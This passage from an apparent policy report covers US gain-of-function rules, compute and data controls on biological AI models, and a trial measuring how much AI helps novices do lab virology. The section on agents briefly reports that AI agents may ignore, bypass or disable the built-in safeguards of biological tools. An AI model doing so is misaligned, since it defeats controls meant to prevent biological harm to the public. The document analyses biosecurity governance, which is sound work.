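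The government's first policy, in March 2012, required agencies to review certain experiments on 15 listed agents and toxins. In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing such projects before funding them.

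In May 2024 the government merged these rules into a single policy with two categories. Research in the riskier category, which covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, needed approval from both the researcher's institution and a health department committee, according to COGR, an association of research institutions. Universities spent a year preparing. Gillum and Vogel held a two-day workshop with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers, who complained of ambiguous language and a lack of usable federal guidance.

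The 2024 policy never came fully into force, because President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 the day before it was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* explains that the order called for an immediate end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The new policy took more than 14 months, and agencies began stopping work before it existed. NIH told researchers in June 2025 that it was terminating or suspending such projects, and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) stopped accepting competitive applications for them.

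### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. A project falls under the ban if it meets both parts of a test. It must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes, and it must be capable of causing significant harm to society, for example to public health, farming or the economy. The outcomes are:

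1. making a biological agent's effects more harmful
2. weakening a useful immune response or the protection that a vaccine gives
3. making the agent resistant to drugs or other countermeasures, or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

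A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. The list closely follows the executive order's, although the order's sixth outcome mentioned only human hosts, as NIH's *Implementation Update* shows.

Earlier policies applied mainly to named agents and types of experiment, whereas this one applies to any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can cause disease or other specified damage. It therefore covers the engineered pathogens that are not on the Select Agent Program's list. Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long campaigned against such research, welcomes the change because no list could anticipate every experiment. He thinks the ban covers work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. NIH funded both teams, so such a rule could have applied before either started its work.

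The change also makes researchers and reviewers rely more on judgement. The policy has a second category, potential dangerous gain-of-function research, for projects that could produce one of the seven outcomes but do not carry a substantial risk of doing so. These projects can still receive funding after review. An outcome counts as potential if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy gives no number for either "substantial" risk, which leads to a ban, or "non-trivial" likelihood, which leads to a review. The law firm analysis published by Mondaq advises institutions to prepare procedures for distinguishing the two that they could defend later.

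The ban is also less absolute than it appears. The opening pages state that some research should not happen "in any circumstance", but another footnote calls for weighing a project's contribution to medical countermeasures against its possible harm. A vaccine project could therefore fall outside the definition, depending on who weighs the two.

### Review, penalties and computational work

To begin the review, the researcher must state in writing whether a proposal is dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. If it might be either, the researcher and a committee at the institution do an initial analysis of its risks and benefits before applying for funding. A funding agency that wants to support the project then asks for a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. The plan must change the experiment so that it involves no dangerous gain-of-function research, rather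 than propose a way to do such research safely.

A single government-wide body then reviews the file to confirm that the project falls outside the ban. It should make a recommendation within 90 days where practicable. An expedited review, meant to take at most 30 days, is available in a declared health or farming emergency, or for work critical to national security, if the likely benefits exceed the risks. The policy calls the body an independent third party, but the funding agencies set it up and its members include officials. Members must confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and the body must publish an annual report.

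Researchers identify their own risky projects, so one who wrongly declares a project harmless may avoid review altogether. Funding agencies are supposed to check every declaration on proposals they are considering, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is harmless each year. If approved work later appears to meet the definition of dangerous research, the researcher must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

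An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. The government may also treat a researcher's violation as the employer's. Institutions must agree that their compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them, so they can be liable for false statements under the False Claims Act, a law for recovering public money obtained by fraud. A researcher can be penalised even for failing to recognise dangerous research that nobody had anticipated. These penalties encourage institutions to comply, but just as strongly encourage them to avoid harmless work close to what the rules restrict.

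The policy exempts purely computational research, unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government has designated as a concern. The exemption covers building models and software, and using them to design new biological agents. The ban or the review applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the agent in a laboratory, so the policy barely affects specialised biological models. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor how AI and biology are converging, but the policy gives that group no power to stop a project.

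Exempting computational work is defensible for preventing accidents, since a computer file cannot infect anyone. But it leaves the policy weaker against deliberate misuse, because a federally funded team could produce a dangerous design that someone else then builds. The policy counts harm from information as harm to society, but the exemption makes it unclear how that applies to computational work.

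### The wait for guidance

Funding agencies had 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to tell institutions how to apply the policy. (Its opening section gives 180 days, but its implementation section and NIH's notice both give 120.) Harvard Medical School keeps a running list of regulatory changes called *Immediate*. A version whose latest entry is dated 16 November still advised institutions to watch for the guidance.

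The delay prolongs the pause on projects that NIH has flagged since 2025, some of which may turn out to be permissible. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), they stay paused until the guidance and the review body are in place. The list of foreign institutions and people of concern was also due within 120 days.

In its summary *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, ASPR, the federal health preparedness agency, promises "a single, clear standard". But the ASM, the main US microbiology society, calls the distinction between dangerous and potentially dangerous research ambiguous and warns that broad definitions and severe penalties will hold back work on infectious disease. Wain-Hobson quotes the ASM's statement and replies that most of the seven categories go back to a well-known 2004 expert report, so microbiologists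 have had two decades to get used to them. That is a fair answer to the objection that the categories are new, but the main difficulty is knowing how likely an outcome must be before the ban applies, which the guidance would have to settle.

### Is identifying a pandemic virus the dangerous step?

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, would apply controls even earlier in the research process. He has argued, including in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in 2022, that the most dangerous step is identifying which viruses could cause a pandemic, even if nobody alters them.

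Esvelt argues that someone who wanted to start a pandemic today would not know which virus to use. Most animal viruses spread poorly among people, and researchers cannot identify the exceptions from a genetic sequence alone. But some programmes collect viruses from wildlife and test them in the laboratory to find those that most threaten humans. If scientists credibly identify one and publish its sequence, he believes thousands of people would have the skills to make it. Research meant to prevent one natural outbreak could then enable several deliberate ones, perhaps at the same time in different places. He compares this to the spread of nuclear weapons and has proposed a treaty against such tests, modelled on the nuclear test ban.

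Esvelt also doubts the benefits. Developers cannot show that a vaccine protects people from a virus that nobody has caught yet, and they designed the first COVID-19 vaccines within days of receiving the virus's sequence. Knowing about a particular virus in advance might therefore save little time.

Virologists who defend this work reply that animal viruses already infect people regularly in nature, and that health agencies can monitor the right farms and markets, stockpile drugs and begin work on vaccines if they know which viruses are adapting to humans. The usual example is earlier research on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, which showed vaccine designers which part of SARS-CoV-2 to target and how to stabilise it. More than 150 virologists signed a 2023 commentary arguing that gain-of-function research had contributed to vaccines and treatments and was already under heavy oversight.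 The objections to the 2026 policy rest on similar reasoning. Allen Segal of the ASM said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that helps to detect, prevent and treat illness.

Much of the disagreement depends on how well laboratory tests predict whether a virus could cause a pandemic. The more accurate the tests are, the more useful their results are to both health agencies and attackers. Defenders of the work therefore cannot consistently claim both that it gives reliable warning of the next pandemic and that an attacker would learn nothing from it. Esvelt's warning about misuse also depends on the tests being able to identify a dangerous virus with some confidence.

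Some leading virologists already doubt the value of prediction. Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen argued in *Nature* in 2018 that surveys of animal viruses could not show which would cause the next pandemic, and that money would be better spent on monitoring people for new infections. Such monitoring preserves much of the benefit that virologists want without ranking wild viruses by how dangerous they might become, the step that worries Esvelt. The case for studying how known human viruses cause disease is separate, and his argument leaves most of it intact.

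The July 2026 policy covers only part of what Esvelt describes. Six of the policy's seven outcomes involve changing an agent or its effect on a host, and the seventh involves recreating an agent that has disappeared. Testing how well an unaltered bat virus infects human cells does not obviously involve any of these.

### What these controls miss

The largest gap is between the licensing and funding controls. A private company that accepts no federal money needs a licence for a listed agent, but the 2026 policy only encourages it to follow equivalent procedures for everything else. Neither control clearly applies if the company engineers a dangerous unlisted virus. The policy's first footnote states that stopping all such research by American organisations would require new legislation, and assigns the question of privately funded work to an interagency group.

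Institutions that take federal money must look for dangerous projects funded from other sources and report them every year. The policy strongly encourages institutions to prevent such projects, but the funding ban does not cover them.

Foreign research is even harder to control. The policy bars federal funding for life sciences research in countries of concern. In other foreign countries, it allows funding for potentially threatening work only if the institution meets American standards. This gives the United States influence over foreign laboratories that want its money, as Fouchier's once did. But a laboratory supported by its own government can ignore the rule, and ending a collaboration may leave American officials knowing less about the work.

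Many dangerous pathogens also occur in nature, so no register of laboratories can cover every source of them. Rules on new experiments also cannot withdraw the H5N1 papers, which have been public since 2012. Later controls, such as restricting access to new datasets or screening orders for synthetic DNA, have to deal with the consequences. Controls on pathogen research are therefore open to the same criticism as controls on AI, that they act too late.

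### Accidents

Licensing and funding rules also protect against accidents, which rules on AI models do little to prevent. In 1977 a strain of influenza that had disappeared two decades earlier returned and spread around the world. Many scientists suspect a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial, and Wain-Hobson mentions an inadequately weakened vaccine as a possible cause.

Even here the American rules have gaps. The NIH guidelines on laboratory safety date from the 1970s and cover only research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, so work with an unmodified pathogen can fall outside them. NIH released a draft replacement in August 2026 that would extend the rules to toxins and to natural agents that cause human disease, according to its comparison of the two (NIH 2026). Institutions would have to report any incident, including a possible exposure, in a laboratory at the two highest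 containment levels. They would also have to report confirmed or possible staff infections and any release that could endanger the community. The draft would still apply only to institutions that NIH supports. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) presents it as a way to widen safety oversight while removing red tape from low-risk research.

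## Computing power and biological data: controlling what models are made from

The US ban on dangerous gain-of-function research exempts purely computational work, so it hardly affects the training of AI models on biological data. Developers need computing power and data to train such a model, and a government can restrict either before the model exists. Regulators have so far preferred to restrict computing power because it is easy to measure. It is a fairly good way to identify the largest general-purpose models, but some specialised biological models need so little that no practical limit would catch them. Some researchers therefore want to restrict access to a narrow set of new pathogen data.

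### How a compute threshold works

Training a model means adjusting its parameters through a vast number of simple calculations, which engineers count as floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold sets a number of operations above which a developer has extra duties, such as reporting the model to the government or testing it for dangerous abilities. Developers can estimate the total before they start. For language models, they usually multiply the number of parameters by six and then by the number of tokens, the small pieces into which they divide the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

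A regulator can therefore act before anyone knows what the finished model will be able to do. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) points out that language models tend to perform better when trained with more computation, so an estimate of that computation gives a rough warning of how capable a model will be. Frontier language models also need hundreds or thousands of advanced chips, and GPT-4 reportedly cost about $63 million to train. Few companies can afford that, so a regulator can identify and consult all of them, and universities and small firms avoid the paperwork.

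A threshold only determines which models a rule covers. The stopping rate depends on what developers must do once a model crosses the threshold.

### The 2023 executive order and what remains

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, because these models are usually much smaller than language models. Companies had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the models' weights and how the models performed in safety tests, but they did not need permission to train or release them. The order also called for a study of the national security implications of biological datasets, especially those on pathogens.

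President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, and no federal threshold has replaced it. The Belfer Center describes American safeguards on frontier models as mostly voluntary. California's 2025 law on frontier developers uses the general threshold of 10²⁶ and has no lower one for biology, so the United States no longer has a compute threshold designed for biological models. The European Union's AI Act uses thresholds of 10²³ and 10²⁵, but only for general-purpose models.

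### Why computing power is a weak guide to biological danger

RoseTTAFold, a popular open-source model that predicts the shapes of proteins, has 130 million parameters. Its developers trained it for four weeks on eight graphics processors. Moulange and colleagues estimate that the training used at most 3.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP and would have cost about $10,000 at 2023 prices. That upper limit is about 270 times below the order's threshold for biology and about 270,000 times below its general one.

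Regulators could set the biological threshold lower still, but a limit low enough to cover RoseTTAFold would apply to anyone who trained a model on a few older processors for a month. Most of the models it covered would be harmless, and regulators would lose the main advantage of a compute threshold, which is that few developers exceed it.

The developers are also harder to regulate than frontier companies. Many are academic groups or start-ups, spread across many countries. Moulange and colleagues warn that this raises the risk of developers exploiting differences between national rules, so many countries may need to harmonise their laws. These developers often lack the money and staff for strong computer security. They also tend to publish their code and weights, because other scientists need these to check and build on the work. American export controls usually exempt published software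 and fundamental research, although Moulange and colleagues found it unclear how the various rules would apply to biological tools.

A more basic problem is that a biological model's danger depends on what it has learned. A compute threshold would treat a model of crop enzymes and a model of how viruses evade immunity alike if both took the same amount of computation to train. Halstead argues in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that such tools may pose greater risks than chatbots and will probably need a separate policy.

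The 2023 threshold would still have covered some important models. The largest version of Evo 2, a model that reads and writes DNA sequences, has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about nine trillion DNA letters. The usual formula puts its training compute at roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 20 times the biological threshold. If the most dangerous biological models are the largest, a threshold of this kind would help regulators identify them. But small models can also have worrying uses, and regulators would need another way to find those.

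### A survey of 1,107 biological tools

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to identify such tools by what they can do. Their Global Risk Index, published in September 2025, is the survey of 1,107 tools that Chan and colleagues cite. They report that developers released almost as many of the tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

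*AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, by Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, explains that the researchers rated each of the 57 leading tools on its capabilities relevant to misuse, its maturity and its availability. They rated 13 tools "Red" (high concern) and 15 "Amber" (for case-by-case examination), according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. The other 29, about half, received neither label.

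Of the 57 tools surveyed, 82.5% had an open-source component, but that figure could include tools that keep some of their code private. A more informative figure is that 8 of the 13 most worrying tools (61.5%) were fully open. The survey also found no correlation between how useful a tool might be for misuse and how easily people could get it, so developers as a group were evidently not keeping the riskier tools more private.

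These percentages come from a small number of tools, so classing one of the 13 differently would have changed the 61.5% by several percentage points. The 57 were leading tools, not a random sample, so the shares may not hold for all 1,107. Manlangit and colleagues note that the index does not name the tools it assessed. Withholding the names is sensible, because a public list could help an attacker choose a tool, but it prevents outsiders from checking the ratings. A Red rating is a judgement about a tool's capabilities and does not show that anyone has used it, or could use it, to cause harm.

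Rating tools by function identifies dangerous ones better than counting operations does, but it is slower. Experts have to examine each tool, usually after its developer has described or released it, and by then an open tool may already have spread. RAND is trying to shorten the delay with a partly automated observatory that will assess new tools as they appear. It plans to publish summaries, share detailed assessments only with trusted governments, and offer a calculator that developers could voluntarily use to judge the risk of their own tools.

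### ESM3 and the European Union's AI Act

ESM3, a family of protein models from the American company EvolutionaryScale, shows how European rules written for general models treat a specialised one. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. The smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters and is free to download for research. The versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters are available only through the company's service, which filters requests for safety.

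*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the AI Act covers models like ESM3. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce serious dangers, including help with biological weapons. To count as general-purpose, a model must first show "significant generality" and be able to competently perform many distinct tasks, but the Act does not say whether many tasks within one science are enough.

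The European Commission's guidelines are narrower, treating a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 generates proteins instead, and the guidelines give models of physical systems as an example of what the rules don't cover. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present, but the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

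Legislators apparently had biology in mind when they wrote the Act. Its preamble mentions lower barriers to developing weapons as a systemic risk, and an annex lists biological sequences among the types of input and output to consider when judging a model. But a specialised model fails the test of generality first, so regulators never get to consider how dangerous it is.

Qureshi and colleagues also state that the smallest ESM3 model, at 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, exceeds the compute criterion about tenfold. That figure looks wrong for the small model and fits the 98-billion-parameter version much better. The small model's 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens they cite imply about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, well below the criterion. On these estimates, the thresholds and models compare as follows.

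| Threshold or model | Training computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| General threshold in the 2023 US order | 10²⁶ |
| EU threshold for presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ |
| Evo 2, largest version | about 2 × 10²⁴ |
| ESM3, largest version | probably about 10²⁴ |
| Biological threshold in the 2023 US order; EU criterion for general-purpose models | 10²³ |
| ESM3, open version | about 6.5 × 10²¹ |
| RoseTTAFold | at most 3.7 × 10²⁰ |

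The lower estimate strengthens the conclusion that the open model is outside the rules, but it weakens Qureshi and colleagues' suggestion that the Commission could drop the language requirement from its guidelines. If the Commission kept the compute criterion, the change would cover the largest ESM3, which the company already controls, but not the version that anyone can download.

Their other suggestions do not depend on computation. The Commission could designate ESM3 directly, on the grounds that its capabilities are equivalent to those of a high-impact model. EU legislators could amend the Act so that a model can be designated for its risk alone, which would be more robust but slow. The EU could also add biological models to its export control list or write rules for them into other legislation, such as the proposed Biotech Act. Qureshi and colleagues prefer combining designation with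 revised guidelines. None of these measures could recall the copies of ESM3 that people have already downloaded, so they would mainly affect later models.

The legal gap is better established than the danger. Qureshi and colleagues judged that ESM3 might make four of the seven steps in a biological attack easier, but they call these ratings subjective and did not test them. They also acknowledge that their model of an attack combines obtaining materials, gaining laboratory access and avoiding detection into one step. Other researchers they cite think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk.

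### When a general agent operates the tools

Another weakness of rules that treat general and specialised models separately is that people can use the two together. An AI agent is a general-purpose model with added memory, planning and the ability to run other software, which can include biological tools. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a July issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how this changes the risk.

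Many biological tools are hard to use because the user has to know which one suits the task, prepare the input correctly, run the tool from a command line and interpret a technical result. An agent can do some of this work, making existing tools usable by people who lack the training, without making any scientific advance. The Forum cites a RAND assessment from June 2026 in which agents could already perform the initial steps of selecting and operating several biological tools. For experts, the concern is that an agent could coordinate many tools at once and help them design something more harmful than they could alone.

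Testing the agent and the tool separately may therefore miss what they can do together. Recent experiments also suggest that agents may ignore, bypass or disable a tool's built-in safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum warns that agents may become able to reproduce some functions of a restricted tool from published papers, which would weaken rules that restrict individual tools. For riskier work, it suggests additional authorisation, logging and human review. Developers would also have to monitor everything an agent does, including the code it runs and the data it opens, because the conversation alone may not reveal a harmful sequence of actions.

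The Forum calls these findings preliminary, and its members are the companies that sell the agents. Agents also give regulators an opportunity that the brief does not emphasise. Nobody can monitor how people use a biological tool once they have downloaded it. But if a novice needs a commercial agent to run it, the agent's developer can see the attempt and refuse to help. Controls on frontier models could therefore cover some misuse of open biological tools, though not misuse by experts who can run the tools themselves or by anyone whose agent uses a capable open-weight model.

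### Leaving dangerous data out of training

Developers can also limit what a biological model can do by choosing its training data. Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. The model then performed poorly on tasks involving viruses that infect humans. EvolutionaryScale found a similar effect when it removed viral proteins from ESM3's training data.

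These results are the best evidence that data controls could work, because they suggest that developers can remove a dangerous ability and keep most of the useful ones. But later work partly undid Evo 2's exclusion, and Chan and colleagues conclude that filtering data is not sufficient on its own. Each developer also has to decide alone which data is too dangerous to include, and its decision does not bind other developers, who may decide differently.

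### Five levels of pathogen data

Restricting the data would address both problems. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels by how much each type is likely to help a model gain dangerous abilities. The scheme would apply only to newly created data. It is unrelated to the biosafety levels of laboratories, despite the similar names.

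| Level | Data covered | Main access rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | None; monitoring is optional |
| 1 | Data that would teach a model the general make-up of viruses infecting humans, animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed access, with activity logs and download limits |
| 2 | Data on traits such as host range and environmental stability, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity |
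| 3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility, severity and immune evasion, for virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use |
| 4 | Data on variants with enhanced traits of this kind, for virus families likely to cause human pandemics | Pre-screening and the closest monitoring |

At the two highest levels, researchers would work inside a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data. They would send their code to the system instead of downloading the data, and staff would check the results before releasing them. Health researchers already use such systems, including OpenSAFELY in England, to study patient records. If a developer trained a model on the most hazardous data, the system would prevent the model's raw weights from being taken out. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that existing systems have not had to support the largest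 AI training runs, which would need special computing clusters or help from a big cloud company.

Some of the other security measures are less developed. The scheme's watermarks would let officials trace a leaked dataset to its source, but they are hard to preserve when someone edits the data. Bloomfield and colleagues also say that nobody has found a way to hide sensitive data from the people who work on it, and that doing so may be impossible. Levels 1 and 2 rely mainly on controlling and tracing data that researchers can take away, so one careless or dishonest user could release a copy that nobody can recall.

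### Who would decide

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would specify which virus families, types of data and quantities belong at each level, and revise the rules regularly. The lead scientist on a project would classify the data before collecting it, and an institutional or regional committee would review that decision by a fixed deadline. The board itself would review the most worrying types of experiment. Scientists could appeal to a separate body.

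Unlike the July 2026 funding policy, the scheme would apply to private companies as well as to institutions with federal grants, and it would cover the data that the policy's computational exemption excludes. Its reviewers would also be independent of the agencies that pay for the research. If Congress is slow to act, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that NIH issue interim rules for the work it funds, but they would prefer a law that binds everyone.

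They also want objective rules, and criticise earlier policies for asking scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated". Yet their own draft uses the same words to define every restricted level. The board would have to replace the phrase with precise lists, and until it did, researchers would face much the same uncertainty as under the funding policy.

The idea has some support among scientists. More than 100 researchers endorsed a general call for data controls, but not the five levels, after a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering. A later article in *Science*, *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, expands on the call and proposes restricting access to a narrow set of pathogen data. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a related framework from NTI, an American security organisation,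 that would apply the same principle to biological AI tools, with stricter checks on users of riskier tools.

### Open science and data that is already public

Scientists have good reasons to resist restrictions on data. Open access lets them check one another's work and combine results from many laboratories, and it matters most to those who cannot produce much data themselves. The NIH committees that already control access to human genetic data can take months to decide on a request, some scientists have found their decisions arbitrary, and appeals are difficult or impossible. Bloomfield and colleagues include deadlines and appeals in their scheme to address these complaints. They also want public money for the secure systems, so that small laboratories can afford to comply.

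The scheme would lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, but that helps only once the outbreak has begun. The research on SARS and MERS that helped the designers of COVID-19 vaccines was done years before the pandemic, and much similar work would probably fall into level 3 today. Qualified scientists could still use such data, but they would need approval, and some might choose a different subject.

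The burden of the rules also depends on how much data they would cover. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, which includes an interview with Jassi Pannu, a co-author of the scheme, gives an estimate of 1% of data. That small share of all biological data could still be a large share of virology data. Level 1 would include new sequences from viruses that infect only crops, because plants are eukaryotes. Yassif, a biosecurity specialist at NTI, considers it unresolved whether access controls can focus on human pathogens or must cover broader sets of data. She favours several tiers over an all-or-nothing rule.

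A harder objection is that the controls would come too late, because public databases already contain the genomes of many viruses, including those that infect humans, and the scheme does not restrict them. Supporters reply that the data most valuable to an attacker is scarcer. A virus's genome is the sequence of its genetic code, which does not show what each change would do. To learn that, scientists have to measure the effects of many variants in the laboratory, which takes money and expertise. Much of this data does not exist yet, so a rule adopted now could still cover it.

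The disagreement is therefore about whether a model needs such measurements. If it can learn what makes a virus dangerous from public sequences alone, controls on new data will achieve little. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that measurements matter a great deal, but they concede that several models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses function. They say the scheme would need revision if this approach proved general enough, and they call for experiments that test how adding or removing particular datasets affects a model. Until researchers have done more of these experiments, the proposed levels are a reasonable hypothesis about which data is dangerous.

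Data controls are harder to evade than compute thresholds. A developer can get around a limit on computing power by writing a more efficient program or renting processors abroad. Someone who cannot obtain restricted laboratory measurements has to produce them, which requires a laboratory, trained staff and often the pathogen itself. This is expensive and more likely to attract attention. The advantage disappears if a foreign laboratory publishes equivalent data, so Bloomfield and colleagues think the scheme can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological research adopts similar rules.

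### The biological data bills in Congress

On 15 September 2026 OpenAI endorsed three bipartisan bills that it said would help prevent AI from accelerating the threat of biological weapons, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats*. The bills deal with biological data and measurement, and each mainly promotes the use of data. OpenAI also backed a provision of a separate bill that would place independent evaluators inside leading AI companies.

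The U.S. Senate's *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026) would have a national laboratory build a single point of entry to biological data, especially data from federally funded research, in a format suitable for training AI models. It authorises $340 million for the first three years. NSCEB's *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026), a summary by the congressional commission on emerging biotechnology, presents the bill as a way to compete with China, which it says exploits open American data while closing off its own. But the bill also requires tiered access and safeguards based on how sensitive the data is, and it limits access for adversarial countries and countries that do not share their own data in return.

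The U.S. Senate's *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act* (2026) would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to set standards that make biological datasets from qualifying federally funded research ready for AI training. Agencies could publish these datasets in a public database. NIST would also have to develop cybersecurity frameworks, but the bill's main provisions cover data quality and format, and do not classify data by biological danger.

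The U.S. House of Representatives' *Standards and Calibration for American Leadership in Engineering Biology Act* (2026), or SCALE Biology Act, would set up a NIST research programme on biological measurement, with $348 million authorised over five years. The programme's tasks include supporting voluntary standards, some of them on biosafety and biosecurity. The bill would require NIST to protect sensitive information in the programme, but its other measures concern research, standards and facilities.

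OpenAI's description of the bills is therefore generous. Better data could help scientists develop vaccines and detect outbreaks, and shared standards would make it easier to apply access rules consistently. But Bloomfield and colleagues note that a lack of standardised, high-quality data has slowed the development of biological models, so providing such data could also help developers build more capable dangerous models. As an AI developer, OpenAI would also benefit from better training data.

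The Web of Biological Data Act comes closest to a control, because its tiered system could enforce something like the five data levels. The bill does not specify which pathogen data is too sensitive to share widely. Its 12-member advisory board would mainly oversee the system and make the data as usable as possible. Only one member would have to be an expert in biosecurity research.

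## How much frontier models help an attacker

Controls on training and on the finished model can prevent at most the harm the model adds. Suppose people who attempt an attack have a 5% chance of success with the internet alone and a 7% chance if they also use a model. A control that kept all of them from using the model would prevent two of every seven successful attacks.

If a model multiplies an attacker's chance of success by R, controls on models can prevent at most 1 − 1/R of successful attacks. That is about 29% when R is 1.4, 50% when R is 2 and 80% when R is 5. The true maximum could be higher, because the formula leaves out people who would never have tried without a model and attacks that a model makes deadlier.

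Researchers estimate R by comparing a group that has AI models and the internet with a group that has only the internet. Good laboratory comparisons are rare. By early 2025, models could beat experts on written virology questions, but, as the AI testing organisation METR explains in a post (2026), it was unclear whether they would let a novice do laboratory work he otherwise couldn't.

### The trial with 153 novices

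*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run in a Massachusetts laboratory in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The trial measured what the models could contribute with the companies' safety filters switched off.

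Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks, which together resembled making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. The laboratory was fully equipped, but participants received no scientific instruction and had to work out for themselves which materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

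Hong and colleagues chose their primary endpoint, the main outcome a study tests, in advance so that they could not pick a more flattering one later. It was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

### What a null result can show at such low numbers

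Only nine people finished the core tasks. If three more people with models had succeeded, their group's rate would have been 9.1% and the models would have looked helpful. Hong and colleagues calculate that the data are compatible with anything from models cutting success by about three-quarters (a ratio of 0.24 between the groups) to models more than doubling it (a ratio of 2.62). If models had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

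The trial rules out the success rates that people expected. Its designers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish, while a panel of biologists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Both groups did far worse. But the forecasters' figures imply that the model group would be 2.25 times as likely to finish as the internet group, and the results do not exclude that ratio. The trial is therefore much better evidence that the work is hard for novices than that models make no difference.

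Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the primary endpoint. They estimate that AI models multiply a novice's chance of completing a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of lying in that range if the statistical model's assumptions are right. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but Hong and colleagues put the probability of at least some benefit at 85.5%. The interval for the primary endpoint also ends at 2.62, by coincidence. For the three core tasks together, the same analysis gives a ratio of only 1.32, so it does not show small gains on single tasks multiplying over a whole sequence.

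Participants who had the models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. An attacker with more than eight weeks might turn such a lead into a finished product, but the trial can't show that.

The estimate could be too high or too low for real attacks. Participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory, hide their work or combine the separate tasks into one process. But they had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture for advice. The models are also more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case for frontier models. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, helped fund the trial and had a seat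 on its advisory board, but Hong and colleagues state that funders had no authority over the design.

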